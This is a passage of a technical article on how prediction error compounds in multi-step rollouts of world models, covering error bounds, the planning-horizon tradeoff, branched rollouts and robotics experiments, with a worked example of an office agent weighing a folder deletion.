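# Compounding error in long rollouts of language-model world models

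## How a world model looks ahead and where error enters

A world model predicts the next state of an environment, or the next observation of it, from the current one and an action. Robots and software agents use world models to try out actions before taking them. The agent feeds a candidate action into the model, feeds the predicted result back in with a second action, and repeats this for a set number of steps. The sequence of predicted states is a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. Every prediction after the first depends on an earlier one, so an early mistake can make all later predictions wrong. Compounding error is the growth of error along a rollout, and it limits how far ahead an agent can usefully look.

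*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the world in their minds and use them to test actions without slow trial and error. The paper finds no consensus on what the term covers. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a broad sense, which covers anything that generates future states, from a narrow one, which requires the model to predict what would happen if the agent took a particular action. Lookahead needs the narrow kind, because a model that generates a convincing next web page regardless of which button the agent presses can't help the agent choose a button.

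### World models in numbers and in text

In control, the state is a list of numbers. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, used simulated walking and swimming robots. The state listed quantities such as positions and velocities, up to 49 numbers in the hardest task, and the action listed the commands to the robot. From these two lists, their neural network predicts how much each number in the state will change over one short time step. Adding the predicted change to the old state gives the new one. Error is easy to define here as the distance between the predicted numbers and the real ones.

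A language model can do the same job in words. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, defines one as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text description of the next state. That text might be a web page, terminal output, another program's response or a user's reply. Some models write out the whole next state, while others write only what changed, because a web page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a click usually alters only a few elements. WebDreamer, the web agent introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for instance, prompts a language model for a short description of an action's effects. Errors are harder to identify in text than in numbers, because two differently worded descriptions can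 both be right, and a nearly perfect one can leave out the only fact that matters.

### One lookahead, step by step

Suppose an office agent has to send out a company's monthly invoices, but the shared drive is full. A large folder that nobody has touched for weeks looks like a good thing to delete. After deleting it, the agent would upload the new time sheets, check them for gaps, merge them into one file, draft a covering letter and, as its sixth action, start the billing job. But the billing job reads its price tables from that folder, and deletion on this drive is permanent.

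Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a similar problem with a real agent, which sets up a software project by changing the Python version of the whole operating system. The change fixes the immediate problem and looks harmless, but it breaks package managers and services that depend on the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the system. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, cite this kind of delayed harm as the reason to check predicted consequences before an agent acts, since the harm can't be detected from the current screen alone.

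Lookahead means using rollouts to compare actions before taking one. The first step is to propose candidate actions. WebDreamer samples several from a language model and then has the model discard those not worth simulating. The office agent might consider deleting the folder, moving it to an archive drive, or compressing some old videos.

Next, the program rolls each candidate forward. Write $M$ for the world model, $s_0$ for the real current state and $a_0$ for the candidate action. The first prediction is $\hat{s}_1 = M(s_0, a_0)$, the second is $\hat{s}_2 = M(\hat{s}_1, a_1)$, and so on to the horizon $H$, where the hat marks a predicted state. The program also needs a way to choose the later actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$. Nagabandi and colleagues draw whole action sequences at random and roll out each one. In WebDreamer, a second module generates a plausible next action from the predicted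 state. A rollout predicts only the effects of the actions chosen for it, so the office agent's rollout can show a billing failure only if those actions include starting the billing job.

To score a rollout, the robot controller adds up the predicted rewards along it. WebDreamer uses a language model to grade each simulated trajectory 1 if the task is complete, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong, then averages the grades over several simulations. Scoring also needs a terminal value estimate, which is a guess at how good everything after the last simulated step will be. WebDreamer's "on track" grade is a crude estimate of this kind.

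With a horizon of three, the office agent's rollout ends with free space on the drive and a set of checked time sheets, and nothing in those three states is a reason against deletion. With a horizon of six, the rollout reaches the billing job, but it shows the failure only if the model has carried the fact that the price tables are gone through five predicted states. If the third description is "drive tidy, all billing files in place", the later steps will build on that, and the sixth state will show the invoices going out. The wording may give no sign of the mistake. The model can also make the opposite mistake and invent a dependency, so that the agent keeps a folder nobody needs.

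Scoring the final predicted state better can partly replace a longer rollout. If the scorer gives a lower score to any permanent loss of files whose use is unknown, a three-step rollout is enough to make deletion look risky. SafePred works somewhat like this. Its world model predicts the next screen and, separately, predicts a summary of the action's long-run effects without generating the screens in between. The summary includes whether the action creates an obstacle that the agent could not undo.

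SafePred's summary is one way to avoid chaining predictions. Another is direct prediction, in which the model receives the current state and the whole sequence of actions and predicts the end state in a single call. The step-by-step method is called recursive prediction. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that recursive prediction exposes the intermediate states but feeds their errors into every later call, while direct prediction avoids this feedback but becomes harder to learn as the horizon grows.

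After scoring the rollouts, the agent takes the first action of the best one, observes the real result and plans again from there (replanning). Engineers call the whole scheme model predictive control. An agent can also replan less often. *AdaReP* (2026) distinguishes a controller that replans at every step from one that replans every $m$ steps and follows the rest of its stored plan in between.

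### Free-running and true-input prediction

A researcher can test a world model in two ways, which give very different results. In true-input prediction, the model receives the real state at every step, so its errors don't carry into later predictions. In free-running prediction, it receives a real state only at the start and then works from its own earlier predictions. Rollouts inside a lookahead are free-running because the real future has not happened yet, so a high true-input score doesn't guarantee a good six-step rollout.

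The second term is established. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (2024), a tutorial on a family of recurrent networks, uses "free-running" in this sense and "driven" for a network that is continually corrected with the true values. Many papers use "teacher-forced" for prediction from true inputs. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) is one of them, and it notes that errors cannot accumulate in this kind of prediction.

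Papers use the more common labels, "open loop" and "closed loop", in opposite senses. For Yu and colleagues, the loop runs from the model's output back to its own input, so open-loop evaluation means predicting from a true history, and closed-loop evaluation tests whether the model stays coherent under its own predictions. *Multi-Task Dynamical Systems* (2022) uses the sense from control theory, in which the loop is feedback from the real system. Its open-loop criterion is a 64-step forecast made without access to the true values, and closed-loop means teacher forcing. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) also follows the control-theory sense, calling a prediction open-loop when it is rolled out from one initial observation.

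"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" also have other meanings. Nagabandi and colleagues use "open-loop" both for free-running prediction and for a robot that carries out a whole plan without taking new observations. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that "closed-loop" can also mean using a world model inside a planning loop or revising the model from evidence gathered in use. To interpret a claim of strong open-loop accuracy, a reader has to find out what went into the model at each step.

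### Where the error comes from

Suppose the office agent's model learned mostly from drives with a recycle bin. Given the true current state and the action "delete", it wrongly predicts that the folder is in the bin and that anyone can restore it. This is an example of one-step error, which is how wrong a world model is about the next state when it is given the true current state. One cause is lack of data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) calls the resulting uncertainty epistemic and expects it to vanish with unlimited data. A model too simple for its environment would still make errors with unlimited data.

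The next call takes the mistaken state, "folder in the bin", as its starting point. Even if the model then makes no further mistakes, its predictions can be wrong about the real drive because they follow from that state. For example, it may predict that the billing job fails, the agent restores the folder from the bin, and the job then runs.

A different problem arises when the model's own outputs stop resembling the states in its training data. A predicted description might list the folder as deleted and also as taking up 40 gigabytes, which no real drive would show. The model's accuracy on real states then doesn't show what it will predict next. *ROTE* (2026), a benchmark of how well networks memorise symbol sequences, states formally that after one wrong prediction the next input may fall outside the range of contexts seen in training, even if the one-step test error is small.

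*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes the same gap in models that generate video of a robot at work. The model is trained to continue from real frames, but in use it must continue from its own imperfect ones, and within seconds objects blur and the robot drifts from its commanded path. The researchers argue that more training of the same kind cannot help, since it never includes imperfect histories. It is less clear how much this affects large language models. A slightly wrong description of a shared drive is still ordinary English, which is common in their training data, so the contradictory folder is more likely to cause trouble than unusual wording.

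No model can predict everything that will happen. A colleague may decide over lunch to bring the billing run forward, or may copy the price tables somewhere else for her own reasons. Chua and colleagues call randomness in the system itself aleatoric, and more data does not remove it. How much of the uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the setting, and an office agent deals with both software and people. Chu and colleagues describe software as largely deterministic, though it branches on error codes and permission checks. They treat social settings separately because people's beliefs about a situation change the situation. Li and colleagues also separate simulated users from simulated software, since users are unpredictable and often don't say what they want.

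In a random environment, a model can at best predict the probability of each outcome. A single rollout samples only one sequence of outcomes, so Chua and colleagues simulate many copies of the current state, each with its own random draws. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that randomness can make even a perfect model show error when a test feeds it a state sampled from its own rollout and compares its next prediction with the real next state. The rollout and the real run may have drawn different outcomes, so a rollout that differs from what later happened does not by itself prove that the model is bad.

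Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or chance depends partly on what the agent has looked at. For example, suppose a settings file records which folder a billing job reads from. Until the agent opens that file, even an excellent model can only guess which folder the job depends on.

### What replanning repairs

Replanning works because each real observation removes the accumulated error. After one real step, the agent starts its next rollout from $s_1$, or at least the part of it that appears on the screen, instead of from the predicted $\hat{s}_1$. Errors in the distant part of a rollout do damage only to the extent that they change the choice of the first action. Nagabandi and colleagues write that the scheme "is known to compensate well for errors in the model".

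If the office agent moves the folder to the archive drive instead of deleting it, again with a horizon of three, the billing job will still fail because the price tables are no longer in the location it reads from. After its third action the agent plans again, and the billing job falls within the horizon for the first time. If the model predicts those three steps correctly, the rollout will include the failure and the agent will move the folder back. The short horizon will then have led to two unnecessary moves and some waiting.

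When the agent deletes the folder, the early steps run the same way. The agent replans after each action, its predictions about the billing job improve as the job gets closer, and after the third action it predicts the failure. By then the folder is gone, and every plan it can make starts from a drive without price tables. Only the rollout made before the first action could have prevented the loss, and that rollout had to be accurate six steps ahead with no real observation to correct it.

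Gu and colleagues base their case for simulation on irreversible actions like this one. Such actions are common on websites, where an agent that explores by trying things and backing out cannot simply go back after submitting an order. Lookahead is therefore most valuable where replanning can do least to correct its errors. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, since a backup can reduce a permanent deletion to an afternoon's delay, and a broken operating system can be reinstalled. The office agent can also avoid relying on a six-step rollout by opening the billing job's settings file before it deletes anything. This adds one harmless step, and the dependency then enters the next lookahead as a real observation.

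## What the mathematics says about error growth and the best horizon

The reliability of a six-step rollout depends on the one-step error and on how a mistake affects later steps. Three laws describe how error grows, each using a different measure of error. The first gives the probability that every prediction is right. The second bounds the distance between the predicted and real states. The third, the simulation lemma, compares the probability of each state under the model with its probability in the real environment.

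### The chance that every step is right

Suppose the office agent's model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time when its input is correct. Its chance of getting two steps right in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, and its chance of getting all six right is $0.95^6$, or 74%. If the chance of a mistake at each step is $e$, a rollout of $H$ steps contains no mistake with probability

$$(1-e)^H.$$

If errors are independent, a model with a 1% error rate per step has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. With a one-step accuracy of 59.9%, which GPT-4 reached in one test on text games, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is less than 1%.

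The formula assumes that mistakes are equally likely at every step and in every rollout. Suppose instead that half of an agent's tasks involve software that the model predicts perfectly, and the other half involve software that it gets wrong at 10% of steps. The average error rate is 5%, so the formula gives a 36% chance that a 20-step rollout has no mistakes. The true figure is 56%, because the easy half never fails. When error rates differ between rollouts, putting the average into the formula always underestimates this chance.

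It also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. The office agent's model may lose track at step three of the fact that the price tables are missing, then recover it at step five if its list of past actions still includes the deletion. With a 5% error rate and a 10% chance of recovery at each step, the final state of a 20-step rollout is right 68% of the time, compared with 36% without recovery. With recovery, the probability stays above two thirds however long the rollout is.

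### How far the predicted state drifts

When the state is a list of numbers, a prediction is almost never exactly right, and the distance from the real state is more informative. Let $d_t$ be that distance after $t$ steps, and let $e$ now stand for the largest one-step error, also a distance. The next prediction can be wrong for two reasons. The model would be off by up to $e$ even from the true state, and it also starts from a state that is already off by $d_t$. Suppose that two inputs a certain distance apart always lead to outputs at most $L$ times as far apart. Then

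$$d_{t+1} \le L\,d_t + e.$$

The rollout starts from the real state, so $d_0$ is zero and the limits for the following steps are $e$, $e+Le$, $e+Le+L^2e$ and so on. After $H$ steps they add up to

$$d_H \le e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $eH$ when $L=1$. Mathematicians call $L$ a Lipschitz constant. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it plays a central part in multi-step prediction error, including for models that predict probabilities.

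Small changes in $L$ have a large effect on the limit. With $e=0.01$ and a horizon of 20, the limit is about 0.57 for $L=1.1$, 0.20 for $L=1$ and 0.09 for $L=0.9$. Doubling the horizon to 40 raises the limit to 4.4 for $L=1.1$ and 0.40 for $L=1$, but barely changes it for $L=0.9$, where the error can never exceed 0.1. A swing with friction has an $L$ below 1 in the long run, because it comes to rest at the same position wherever it starts. A pole balanced on its end has an $L$ above 1. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) gives the example of a robot about to lose its balance, where a small push on one leg determines whether it falls.

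The same bound holds whether $L$ describes the model or the real environment, but the meaning of $e$ changes. It is the one-step error on real states if $L$ describes the model, and on the model's own predicted states if $L$ describes the environment. True-input prediction measures only the error on real states, so a model can score well on it and still drift quickly if small differences in its input cause large differences in its predictions.

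### The simulation lemma

In a random environment, we have to compare probabilities. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the billing job fails 30% of the time and the model's predicted chance of failure is 20%, the distance is at least 0.1. Let $e$ now be the largest total variation distance, over all current states, between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's 2002 simulation lemma bounds the resulting error in a predicted return, the sum of rewards along a rollout.

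The two state distributions can differ after a step because they differed before it, and because the model adds up to $e$ of new error. Passing two distributions through the same transition can't make them easier to tell apart, so the old difference does not grow. After $t$ steps the distance is at most $te$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward at that point is also off by at most $te$, and over $H$ rewards the error in the return is at most

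$$0+e+2e+\dots+(H-1)e = e\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

The error can grow with the square of the horizon $H$ because an early mistake affects every later reward. If the model also predicts the wrong rewards in states it gets right, this adds a term that grows only in proportion to $H$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the horizon-squared error a major issue in learning models.

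Predicting each future state directly from the real current state can remove part of this quadratic growth. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) studies deterministic environments and trains a separate function for each number of steps ahead. For a one-step model, its bound on the return error multiplies two constants by $H(H-1)/2$. The first constant reflects the ordinary difficulty of learning to predict, and the second reflects the extra difficulty of learning from longer action sequences. Direct prediction lowers the multiplier on the first constant, which is usually the larger, to $H-1$, so at a horizon of 20 it falls from 190 to 19. The multiplier on the second constant stays at 190, so the bound still grows quadratically with the horizon.

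Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the original lemma is much too pessimistic over long horizons. It adds a further share $e$ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all the probability is misplaced. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the model's distribution and the true one. At least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps the overlap is at least $(1-e)^t$ and the distance is at most $1-(1-e)^t$. With $e=0.01$, the correction hardly matters at 20 steps, where it lowers the limit on the return error from 1.9 to 1.8. At 300 steps it lowers the limit from 448.5 to 205. The original limit is useless at that length because the return itself can't exceed 300.

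Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches this limit, so no better limit is possible without further assumptions. In the real environment, an agent in a good state stays there and earns 1 at every step. The model wrongly gives it a chance $e$ per step of falling into a bad state, where it earns nothing from then on. This error is similar to the office agent's model predicting a permanent failure that would not really happen.

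Many analyses use a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a fixed horizon. A reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, so the effective horizon is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or about 100 steps for $\gamma=0.99$. With that discount and $e=0.01$, the original lemma limits the error to 99 out of a possible 100, and the corrected version limits it to about 50. Lobel and Parr point out that, in the worst case, model error has the same effect as heavier discounting. Here it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.98, which halves the effective horizon.

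### Why the laws do not contradict each other

Error can grow exponentially with the horizon under one bound and linearly under another, but both bounds come from the same recursion. Total variation distance never increases when two distributions pass through the same transition, so it grows linearly, like the drift bound with $L=1$. Lobel and Parr's correction replaces the linear bound with $1-(1-e)^t$, which equals the chance of at least one mistake in $t$ independent steps with error rate $e$. For 20 steps at a 1% error rate, the linear bound is 0.20 and the corrected bound is 0.18.

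Exponential growth appears only when the error measure accounts for the size of an error, which total variation distance does not. Fan and Ramadge note that in a deterministic environment this distance equals 1 whenever a prediction differs from the real state. A robot arm a millimetre from its predicted place therefore counts as completely wrong, just like one a metre away. For a model that is always slightly off, the simulation lemma gives no useful limit, so the drift bound is more suitable.

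For text, it is often more natural to count the steps at which the model gets an important fact wrong, such as whether a folder is on a drive. There is no obvious distance between two descriptions of the drive that would give a meaningful $L$. Even where distance is meaningful, exponential drift can't continue indefinitely in practice. An arm's reach, for example, limits how far it can be from its predicted position.

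### Trading model error against the terminal value estimate

All of this makes shorter rollouts look better, and a rollout of zero steps contains no compounding error at all. But a short rollout leaves more to the terminal value estimate. If the agent predicts $k$ steps, it scores a plan as

$$\hat r_0+\gamma\hat r_1+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}\hat r_{k-1}+\gamma^k\hat V(\hat s_k),$$

where the $\hat r$ are predicted rewards and $\hat V$ is the terminal value estimate. Each further step adds model error. It also pushes the value estimate further into the future, where discounting shrinks any error in it.

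Take an invented case with a discount factor of 0.95 and a value estimate that is off by 10. Suppose that compounding adds an error of 0.1 at the first step, 0.2 at the second, 0.3 at the third and so on. Ignoring the discount on these smaller errors, the total is at most

$$10(0.95^k)+0.1\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

| Steps $k$ | Error from value estimate | Error from model | Total | Total if model error is halved | Total if value error is halved |
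|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 9.03 | 0.30 | 9.33 | 9.18 | 4.81 |
| 4 | 8.15 | 1.00 | 9.15 | 8.65 | 5.07 |
| 7 | 6.98 | 2.80 | 9.78 | 8.38 | 6.29 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 5.50 | 11.49 | 8.74 | 8.49 |
| 20 | 3.58 | 21.00 | 24.58 | 14.08 | 22.79 |

The best horizon is 4. The fourth step removes 0.43 of value-estimate error and adds 0.40 of model error, while a fifth would remove 0.41 and add 0.50. Halving the model error raises the best horizon to 7, and halving the value-estimate error instead lowers it to 2. Halving both leaves it at 4, because it depends only on their ratio. So a better agent doesn't necessarily need a longer horizon. Any horizon from 2 to 6 comes within 4% of the lowest total error, but a horizon of 20 is far worse than no rollout at all.

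*HaM-World* (2026) reports a curve of this kind on four simulated control tasks. The test varied only the planning horizon, using the same trained models. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the system's usual horizon of six, and planning took three to five times as long.

A good value estimate can make up for a short rollout. For the office agent, a penalty for permanent file loss made three steps enough. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds a learned estimate of long-term value to the rewards it predicts. On one control task, agents with horizons of 5 and 9 eventually performed equally well, although the one with the longer horizon learned faster.

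Model error also varies between states, so one horizon may not suit them all. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao et al., 2019) trained an agent to estimate how much error would accumulate around each state and to set the horizon accordingly. The agent learned significantly more efficiently than the comparison methods. An office agent might likewise look six steps ahead in a familiar file system but only one step ahead in a program it has never used.

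### Branched rollouts

A world model can also generate practice data for training a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) generate many short "branched rollouts", which start from states the agent visited in the real environment and run for $k$ steps using the model and the current policy. An earlier policy collected the starting states, and the current policy might have visited different ones. Error therefore comes from both the model and the outdated starting states.

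Write $\epsilon_m$ for the model's one-step error on the old policy's data and $\epsilon_\pi$ for the difference between the two policies' choices of action, both as total variation distances. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward. Janner and colleagues prove that the current policy's real return falls short of its return in branched rollouts by at most

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k+1}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{(\gamma^k+2)\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

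The terms containing $\gamma^k$ shrink as the rollout gets longer, because the rollout's result depends less on where the old policy went. The last term grows, because the model contributes more steps. Despite these opposing effects, the bound is always smallest at $k=0$, which means not using the model. Adding one step to a rollout of length $k$ removes $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$ from the bracket and adds $(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\gamma^k$ is at most 1, the step always adds more than it removes, even if the model makes no errors on the old data.

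The $2\epsilon_\pi$ in the last term comes from a worst-case assumption about generalisation. The proof allows the model to be completely wrong wherever the new policy behaves differently from the old one. Janner and colleagues measured what really happens and found that model error did rise as the policies moved apart, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They then replaced $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$ with $\epsilon_{m'}$, the model's error under the new policy. After collecting the terms in $\epsilon_\pi$, the bracket becomes

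$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(k\,\epsilon_{m'}+\frac{\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_\pi\right).$$

Now adding one more step to the rollout reduces the bound as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi>\epsilon_{m'}$. Using the model helps if its error under the new policy, $\epsilon_{m'}$, is smaller than the change in the policy, $\epsilon_\pi$.

However, the bound is a poor guide to the exact rollout length. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi=0.10$, the best $k$ is 11 if $\epsilon_{m'}$ is 0.09 and 69 if it is 0.05. Few researchers could measure model error precisely enough to choose between these lengths. Janner and colleagues used rollouts of 1 to 25 steps in their experiments.

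Fan and Ramadge raise two objections to this analysis. First, they find it contradictory that a nearly perfect model makes long branches look best, since compounding error always increases with length. These claims are compatible because the bound adds model error to the error from outdated starting states, and a longer branch reduces the second error. Their other, more serious objection is that the proof is about random transitions, while the experiments used a deterministic simulator, in which total variation distance is 1 whenever the model is even slightly off. Strictly, then, the bound gives no information about those experiments.

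Fan and Ramadge's own analysis covers deterministic environments and measures error as the distance between states. Their error bound always rises with branch length, so the bound itself gives no reason to use the model for more than zero steps. The reason is that a policy trained on zero-step rollouts would learn nothing about the consequences of its actions. They show that short branches keep the error under control even when $L$ is slightly above 1, provided that discounting within the branch outweighs the stretching of distances between states.

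### The effective planning horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, reached a similar tradeoff without any terminal value estimate. They considered an agent that estimates a model from limited data and then plans perfectly within it. Success depends on a fixed discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the agent may plan with a smaller one, $\gamma$, and so ignore the distant future. Suppose the agent has seen $n$ samples of what follows each action in each state, and knows the rewards. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it loses no more than

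$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

compared with the best possible policy. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The first term is the cost of shortsightedness and disappears as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of an inaccurate model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so a less accurate model calls for a shorter planning horizon.

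The new element is $|\Pi_\gamma|$, the number of policies that could be best for some set of transition probabilities, given the rewards. At $\gamma=0$ only immediate rewards count, so unless there are ties, a single policy is best whatever the model predicts. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at a high enough $\gamma$ at least 256 of them can be best. Choosing among so many policies from a few samples leads to overfitting, where the chosen policy happens to suit the errors in the data. This is a form of model exploitation, which means choosing a plan because the model is wrong in its favour. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later found that the number of candidate policies appears to rise gradually with $\gamma$, so lowering $\gamma$ a little reduces overfitting a little.

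Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions each, using $\gamma_{\text{eval}}=0.99$. The agent learned its model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. As $\gamma$ increased, the agent's loss fell and then rose, and the best $\gamma$ was higher when the agent had more data. On average, the best $\gamma$ stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of two or three steps, compared with a true horizon of about 100. The environments and datasets were very small, so the direction of the effect is more likely to hold in other settings than its size.

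The same pattern appeared when the simulator was accurate but the agent could sample it only a limited number of times. On a larger planning task, Jiang and colleagues ran a tree search with 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated sequences per decision. An intermediate search depth gave the highest reward each time, and the best depth increased with the number of sequences. They also found a practical way to choose $\gamma$. The agent learns a model from part of its data, plans with several values of $\gamma$, and scores the resulting policies in a model learned from the rest. This procedure performed nearly as well as the best fixed $\gamma$ at every dataset size.

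How much reward an agent loses by planning over a short horizon also depends on the environment. Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied agents with accurate models in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* and identified features of the rewards and transitions that limit this loss.

### Does language-model accuracy decay exponentially?

A popular argument applies $(1-e)^n$ to the tokens of a language model's output. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely right only 37% of the time, and long answers are hopeless. Yann LeCun made a well-known version of this argument in 2023. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that tokens are not equally important. Most follow from grammar and from the text so far, and their error rate falls as the context grows. A few key tokens, such as factual claims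 and logical connections, carry most of the risk. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, the chance of a correct output is roughly

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

with $e_{\text{non}}$ close to zero. Reliability then depends on how $k$ grows with length. If $k$ grows like the logarithm of $n$, accuracy falls only as a power of $n$. If it grows like the square root, the fall is faster but still slower than exponential. If $k$ stops growing, accuracy levels off.

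The objection to treating all tokens alike is convincing, but the evidence for slower-than-exponential decay is weaker. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. A constant 9% would still give exponential decay, but at a lower rate. With a 1% error rate on each key token, a 1,000-token text with 90 key tokens would have a 40% chance of success, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. At 10,000 tokens, the chance would fall to about 0.01%. Decay is slower than exponential only if the share of key tokens falls as the text grows. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, and their main evidence is a method that compressed the context by 99% and lost less than 1.5% in accuracy. They acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and describe their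 framework as "a synthesis, not a derivation".

In a world-model rollout, one predicted state may contain hundreds of tokens, and most slips in wording do no harm, so $e$ should be the chance of getting an important fact wrong in a whole step. This removes much of the pessimism in the token-by-token argument. But every new action changes the environment and adds at least one new fact to get right, so the number of key decisions, $k$, grows in proportion to the horizon. The chance of avoiding an important error is then $(1-e)^H$ again, with $H$ counted in steps instead of tokens. For $k$ to level off, later steps would have to become nearly certain once the model had settled the early facts. This is plausible for a routine such as checking and merging time sheets, but less so for a series of unfamiliar web pages.

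Arbuzov and colleagues also point to self-correction and to majority voting over several samples, both of which violate the assumption that mistakes are never repaired. Voting helps when samples go wrong in different ways, but it does little when the model lacks a fact, because every sample then makes the same mistake. If the office agent's model predicts as if all drives have a recycle bin, 20 sampled rollouts will all restore the folder. Arbuzov and colleagues also describe how the text after a key error remains fluent and consistent with it, as happened in the rollout where the billing files were still in place.

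### What worst-case bounds leave open

An upper bound limits how large an error can get, but the actual error can be close to zero. A lower bound on one kind of accuracy doesn't guarantee good decisions either. If a model overestimates the return of every candidate plan by the same amount, the agent still picks the best one, but a much smaller error that affects only one plan can change the choice. In Lobel and Parr's worst case, the model underestimates the return of the best plan and overestimates the return of the plan the agent chooses, so the loss is twice the error in the predicted returns.

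Ranking two models by one-step error can also be misleading. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction study of a model called LeWorldModel, compared three saved versions whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. Lower error went with better planning at short horizons, but at longer ones the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions because their plans overshot the goal. The study suggests that a more accurate model leads the planner to choose extreme actions. However, the versions also differed in how much history they received, and three versions are too few to separate the two explanations.

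The drift bound is especially loose when an environment damps errors, because it applies the same $L$ to every error. $L$ is set by the most sensitive direction, and most errors lie in other directions. If the office agent's model gets the size of the large folder wrong, deleting the folder removes that error from the description of the drive, while an error about the price tables persists.

Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, show that the drift bound can far exceed the measured error. Their models predict the changing states of networks whose nodes can represent agents, tools or tasks, for example. They prove the bound for these models and estimate the amplification per step from the network's connections and the model's weights. The estimates ranged from 8.7 for a simple chain to 225 for a fully connected network. Even 8.7 would allow an error to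 grow by a factor of about $10^{30}$ in 32 steps. But measured error stayed nearly flat between steps 4 and 32 on every type of network, and errors they injected into models with fixed connections quickly died away. Error grew slightly faster on networks with higher estimates, but the estimates did not predict which rollouts would diverge, since all three test runs diverged on a type of network with an estimate of 24 and none did on the one with 225.

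## Experiments with learned models in robotics and simulated control

Compounding error is easiest to measure in robotics, where a simulator supplies the true state at every step. Some experiments plot this error against the number of steps. Others give an agent rollouts of different lengths and compare its scores. The scores matter more to someone building an agent, and they don't follow directly from the error curves.

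### How prediction error grows

Whether error compounds at all depends mostly on the environment, as Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found. They built an artificial system whose stability they could set directly. Its state $s$ is three numbers, its action $a$ is one, and it moves according to

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \text{noise}.$$

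Every diagonal entry of the matrix $A$ is $\rho$, and every entry below the diagonal is zero. In the long run, a small difference between two states shrinks or grows by a factor of about $\rho$ per step, so $\rho$ plays much the same role as $L$ in the drift bound. For each value of $\rho$, they trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs and tested free-running prediction on 100 others.

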